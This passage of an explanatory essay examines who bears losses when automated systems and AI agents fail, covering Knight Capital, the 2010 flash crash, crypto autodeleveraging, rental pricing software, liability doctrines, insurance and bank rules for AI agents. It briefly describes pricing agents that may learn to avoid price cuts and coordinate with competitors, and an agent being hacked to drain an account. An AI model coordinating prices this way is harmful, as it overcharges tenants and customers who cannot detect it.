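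If an organisation ignores any monitor whose output differs sharply from the rest, a hacked or broken monitor can do little damage, but the same rule would discard the output of the only monitor that had detected a real fault. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a tension between robustness and diversity. One compromise is to follow the majority in routine cases and have a person investigate large differences.

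Drills can measure shared blind spots directly. Suppose an organisation plants 200 faults and each of ten monitors misses 20. If the misses were independent, the chance of all ten missing any particular fault would be one in ten billion. If all ten miss the same 15 faults, they share a blind spot, and the organisation knows which faults to study.

The table matches the surprises discussed so far to the signals that would reveal them.

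| Surprise | Signal that would reveal it | Who holds the data | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system treats the same case differently each time | Repeated runs of one file | The system's owner | Before deployment |
| A fault hits a small group of people | Error or refusal rates for that group | The system's owner | Within about a day, if someone looks |
| Several systems fail on the same cases | Shared errors on common test cases | Whoever runs the test | Before deployment, if the test includes the right cases |
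| Many firms depend on one supplier | Registers of suppliers | Firms and their regulators | Before a failure |
| Traders all start selling | Similar holdings beforehand, then falling prices and few offers to buy | Regulators and exchanges | Holdings weeks ahead, prices within seconds |
| Fake orders mislead a market | Orders that someone repeatedly places and cancels | Exchanges, and the audit trail for shares and options | Usually the next day or later |
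| Prices stay too high | Regret in a seller's records, or unusually steady margins | Sellers, or anyone with price and cost data | Months or years |
| An error spreads between agents | Linked logs that trace it from one agent to the next | Each agent's owner | Usually after the damage |
| Agents rely on the same false source | Logs from several agents that point to one document | Each agent's owner | Usually after the damage |
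| All the monitors miss a fault | Planted faults that none of them reports | Whoever runs the drill | Before a real failure |

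## Who pays when machine interactions go wrong

Monitoring, halts and backup staff all cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay for them if other people bear the losses they would prevent. Suppose an automated system saves its operator $30,000 a day and causes an expected loss of $50,000 a day, of which the operator bears a fifth. The operator deploys the system because it comes out $20,000 a day ahead after bearing $10,000 of the loss. Other people bear the remaining $40,000, so society as a whole is $20,000 a day worse off. The operator would have to bear more than 60% of the loss to have a reason to stop.

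Making the operator liable for everything may not solve this if the losses come all at once. A fully liable operator would soon switch off a system that lost $50,000 every day. Suppose instead that the system does no harm on 999 days out of 1,000 and causes a loss of $50 million on the other one. The expected loss is the same, but an operator with only $10 million goes bankrupt on the bad day, and its victims never get the other $40 million. The operator again bears only a fifth of the loss, even though it is legally liable for all of it. So automation that replaces frequent small errors with rare large ones can also shift costs onto other people without any change in the law.

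### A firm that paid for its own mistake

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the trouble began in 2005, when Knight moved some code in the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. This broke a function that Knight no longer used but had left in place. In July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders set off the broken function. The program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders to the market.

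Before trading opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control would have shown about 19,000 orders going out for each one coming in.

Knight Capital's IT failure disrupted prices in more than 140 stocks, and a group of investors had to rescue the firm from bankruptcy, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. The investors took most of the company, so its existing shareholders bore much of the firm's loss. The SEC's $12 million penalty added less than 3% to that loss.

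Much of Knight's loss was a gain for the traders on the other side, so Knight may well have paid more than the net harm to society. Managers have a reason to look for dangers when their firm bears the full loss, but they can still miss them. The SEC found that in its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

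### Trades that stood and trades that didn't

Knight had to keep most of its unwanted trades because of a rule that exchanges had adopted after the 2010 flash crash. On the evening of 6 May 2010, exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., a cut-off that nobody had known while trading. For a share that had cost $40, the cut-off was $16, so someone who sold at $15 got the share back, but someone who sold at $17 lost $23.

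Cancelling trades also hurt some people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a trader bought a share at $15 and sold it at $35 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she has sold a share she never owned and has to buy one at $40. She loses $5 instead of making $20. A trader who fears this may stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed. The joint report on the 2010 crash lists the danger of cancelled trades among the factors firms weighed when deciding whether to withdraw that afternoon.

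In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed cut-offs for cancelling trades. When an event affects more than 20 stocks, exchanges cancel trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price. In Knight's case, trades in only six stocks qualified. The rule made traders who had dealt with Knight more certain that their trades would stand, and it stopped Knight from passing most of its loss back to them.

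### When winning traders cover the losses

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Over two days, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, including $3.21 billion in one minute, according to CoinGecko.

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. A trader needs to post only a small part of a position's value as collateral, so a fast price fall can cost her more than she posted. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes how exchanges then, as a last resort, take money from traders who are winning.

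Suppose a coin costs $100. Lena posts $1,000 to bet that 100 coins will rise, and Omar bets that 100 coins will fall.

1. The exchange tries to close a losing position before its collateral runs out. It would close Lena's at $91, after she had lost $900.
2. If the price falls too fast, the exchange may not find a buyer until $88. Lena has now lost $1,200, which is $200 more than she posted.
3. The exchange covers the $200 from its insurance fund, if there is money left in it.
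4. If the fund is empty, the exchange ranks the traders who are winning, usually by their profit multiplied by their leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the collateral behind it.
5. Starting at the top of the list, it closes positions until it has covered the shortfall. If Omar is first, it might close his at $90, the price at which Lena's collateral ran out. He makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the missing $200 covers her loss.

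Exchanges with this ranking handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures. On 10 October, one of them, Hyperliquid, used the procedure to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra compared the outcome with other ways of sharing the loss and estimated that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to.

Unlike the sellers of 2010, Omar could have read the rule before he traded, but he couldn't have known his place in the ranking, because it depends on everyone else's positions. He may also lose far more than $200. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* explains how a forced closure can leave a trader unprotected. If Omar owned 100 coins and had made his bet only to offset changes in their price, he now holds the coins without that protection during a crash, and a further fall of $10 per coin would cost him $1,000.

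*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) compares ways for an exchange to cut winning positions. Cutting them all by the same proportion is simple and predictable but doesn't deal with the riskiest positions first. Cutting the riskiest positions first makes the exchange safer, but a few traders may bear most of the cost.

In traditional markets, a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers, and its member firms share any loss that its other resources don't cover. Small traders usually don't have to contribute, and people can take disputes to court. That is slower, and it doesn't always protect the traders who made a profit. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) uses the March 2022 nickel crisis for comparison. When nickel prices soared, the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades. Firms that lost their profits sued, and the English courts sided with the exchange.

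Making winners pay also encourages risk-taking. Lena can't lose more than $1,000 however far the price falls, so she has less reason to keep her bet small. The exchange may lose business too. Chitra reports that by late November 2025, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half, while some competitors had recovered, and that several traders blamed its treatment of winners.

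### Tenants, operators and workers

People who lose money in a crash know about it, but a tenant whose landlord uses rental software can't tell what her rent would otherwise have been. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the software adds $25 a month, or $300 a year. Even if she knew she was overpaying, few lawyers would take a case worth $300. Unless somebody brings a case for many tenants at once, tenants bear the whole loss, and the landlord and the software company have no financial reason to prevent it. Shoppers who overpay by a few cents have even less chance of getting their money back.

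In other cases, the victims can see the harm but the wrong party gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

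An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and that its software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that nearly always worked, and Bainbridge had argued decades earlier that people can't do this kind of monitoring well.

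Regulators can avoid scapegoating the operator. After a Citigroup trader accidentally set off European share sales in 2022, British regulators fined the bank about £62 million for weak controls.

Firms can also use AI, such as scheduling software, to move ordinary business risk onto their workers, as Pegah Moradi and Karen Levy argued in *The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2020). Suppose a café used to give a waiter a six-hour shift at $20 an hour, so he earned $120 whether or not customers came. With software that predicts demand, the café has him work four hours on quiet days and eight on busy ones. If these are equally common, he still averages $120 a day, but he makes $80 on some days and $160 on others, perhaps with a day's notice. The café no longer pays for idle hours, but he can't plan around his income.

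Nothing has malfunctioned here, so safety checks wouldn't help him. Some American cities and the state of Oregon require certain large employers to publish schedules two weeks ahead and pay extra for late changes, which shifts part of the cost back to the employer.

### A loss without a mistake

Liability rules are hardest to apply when two agents cause a loss together and each did what its owner wanted. Suppose a cold-storage company's agent switches off the cooling for up to 30 minutes at a time when electricity is expensive. The electricity supplier's agent raises prices when demand rises. One hot afternoon, many cold stores switch off together and then restart together. Demand jumps, the price goes up, and they all switch off again within minutes. Each pause stays within the 30-minute limit, but the rooms slowly warm up, and a clinic loses vaccines worth $100,000.

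Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. The cold store could prevent it with a control that overrides the agent when a room gets warm, at a cost of $3,000 a year. The supplier could also prevent it by smoothing its prices, but that would cost $20,000. Assume no contract settles who pays.

Under negligence law, a firm pays if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented, an approach that dates from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. The control costs less than $5,000, so the cold store was careless if it could have foreseen the accident. But if nobody had seen agents interact in this way before, the cold store can argue that it had no reason to buy the control.

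Selbst argues that negligence law "ceases to function" where unforeseeable errors are the norm. He writes that AI might reduce the number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to recover any compensation. He is discussing tools that advise a human user, but the problem seems worse here because neither firm could inspect the other's agent.

The first accident makes the next one foreseeable, so negligence law should work better over time. Selbst doubts that courts will learn fast enough, because AI companies are secretive and their products change quickly. Even if courts do, the first clinic still bears the loss from its accident.

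Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This helps the clinic, but the accident required both agents, so the court has to divide the damages. If each firm pays half, each expects to lose $2,500 a year. That is less than either precaution costs, so neither firm acts and the accidents continue. The firms could split the cost of the control at $1,500 each, but first they would have to discover that their agents interact.

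Product liability would help the clinic less than its reputation for being strict suggests. Selbst explains that American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable when a product differs from its blueprint, as with a soda bottle that explodes. Both agents here matched their blueprints. To prove a defective design, the clinic would often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back many of the questions that negligence raises.

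The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should instead fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. A court that followed him would make the cold store liable for the full $5,000 a year. The company would then spend $3,000 on the control, and society would be $2,000 better off.

This is the best rule for the example, but only because the example states all the costs. A real court may not know which precaution was cheapest until someone reconstructs how the agents interacted, which takes both firms' records. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier question: who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the answer? That would usually be a firm that runs or builds an agent, not the clinic. Firms might then keep fewer records to seem less well placed, unless courts treat missing records as a reason to hold them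 liable.

Compulsory insurance protects victims when an operator can't pay. Under a British law of 2018, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under a similar rule, the clinic would get its money while the two firms' insurers argued about the records. Insurers could also encourage precautions, as they do when they give discounts for fire sprinklers.

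| Rule | Does the clinic get its money? | Does anyone install the $3,000 control? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not if the accident was unforeseeable | Probably only after an accident |
| Strict liability, split equally | Yes, if both firms can pay | Only if the firms cooperate |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Yes, if the cold store can pay | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the policy's limit | Only if an insurer knows to ask for it |

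### Why insurers are wary

Insurance depends on claims being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, and the insurer can set a price and keep a modest reserve. If the firms use similar models and their claims have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about $45 million. Signing up more firms would hardly reduce the risk per firm, because correlated losses don't average out.

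Insurers are already limiting their cover. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims from any actual or alleged use of AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

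Some insurers, including Munich Re, do sell AI cover. One advantage of excluding AI from policies is that an uninsured operator has more reason to be careful, as long as it could afford to pay for the damage. If it couldn't, its victims lose the protection that insurance would have given them.

Contracts also leave losses with customers. Cloud companies usually compensate for downtime with credits against future bills, so a shop that lost a day's sales in the AWS outage of October 2025 would normally have borne most of the loss. The victim of an attack like the Hugging Face incident may have no contract with the agents' owner.

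American nuclear law offers one way to insure rare disasters. Each operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every such operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit. A similar pool would give AI companies a reason to watch one another. It would be harder to run, because the government can't count AI agents as easily as reactors.

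### What European and American law covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

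The directive comes close to covering harm caused by two agents that both worked as designed. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. But this test for defects depends on what is foreseeable, so it has the same problem Selbst raised.

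Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property that someone uses exclusively for work doesn't count. So if the clinic were in France, it couldn't claim for its vaccines, although a patient harmed by a spoiled dose could. A trader or tenant who had lost only money couldn't claim.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules have to rely on national law.

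In the United States, the main cases about pricing software involve rents. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes the Justice Department's case against RealPage, which alleged that the company's software had inflated rents for millions of tenants. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle without paying anything or admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it could train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

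Tenants had also sued, and more than two dozen landlords and managers agreed to pay them over $141 million, including $50 million from the property manager Greystar. If three million tenants split that equally, each would get about $47 before lawyers' fees, which is less than two months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated.

Since December 2025, New York law has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices between them. Since January 2026, California law has barred businesses from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends.

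These laws are aimed at shared tools and may not cover two landlords whose separate agents both learn to avoid price cuts. A small experiment by Jain and Kiran suggests that agents may need little contact to coordinate. Two Gemini agents ran competing firms that each chose how much to make of two products. Each firm dominated one product after two rounds when the instructions emphasised efficiency, but the firms had only partly specialised after five rounds when the instructions emphasised beating the competitor. Ten rounds with one model is weak evidence, but neither set of instructions could sensibly be read as an agreement. Calabresi's approach would still work here, because each firm could test its agent in a simulated market before using it, which customers couldn't do.

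### When an agent spends its owner's money

American banks have started to settle who pays through their terms and conditions. According to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo has treated instructions from a customer's AI agent as the customer's own since 24 November 2026, even when the agent exceeds its authority. A customer who withdraws the agent's permission has to keep proof and remains responsible until the bank knows. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, PNC and Citizens have also told customers that they, not the bank, bear the losses. Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, but they don't cover the bank's own AI agents.

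The banks can enforce these terms only as far as the law allows. A federal rule, Regulation E, generally limits a customer's loss from a stolen card to $50 if she reports it within two business days. But if she has given someone access to her account, the rule doesn't protect her from that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them. No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

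In July 2026, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, pointed out that someone who hires a human agent is typically responsible only for what the agent does within its instructions, and the agent is responsible for the rest. An AI agent has no legal identity and can't be sued, so Bailey asked whether its owner should be liable for everything it does, as with a tool. Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) quotes him warning that owners might then have to constrain their agents in ways that hold back innovation. The UK Treasury is consulting on new payment rules.

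The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in November that accountability, liability and compensation for agents' transactions remained unresolved. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, who it was acting for and what authority it had. The trade body UK Finance (2025) had already warned that liability is hard to assign when several agents act in a chain.

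An agent's authority can be unclear even when the records are complete. Suppose a woman tells her shopping agent to keep the fridge full, and a dairy's sales agent offers 20% off a year's milk if it is paid for in advance. Her agent accepts and spends $400. Both agents did what they were built to do, and her instruction doesn't make clear whether hers exceeded its authority. She could have set a weekly spending limit with almost no effort, so Calabresi's rule might make her pay, as Wells Fargo's terms do.

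The same reasoning leads to a different answer if a thief hacks her agent and empties her account. She can't secure the AI company's servers, but the company can, and the bank can delay an unusual transfer. Citi's terms make her bear the loss even though she is the least able to prevent it.
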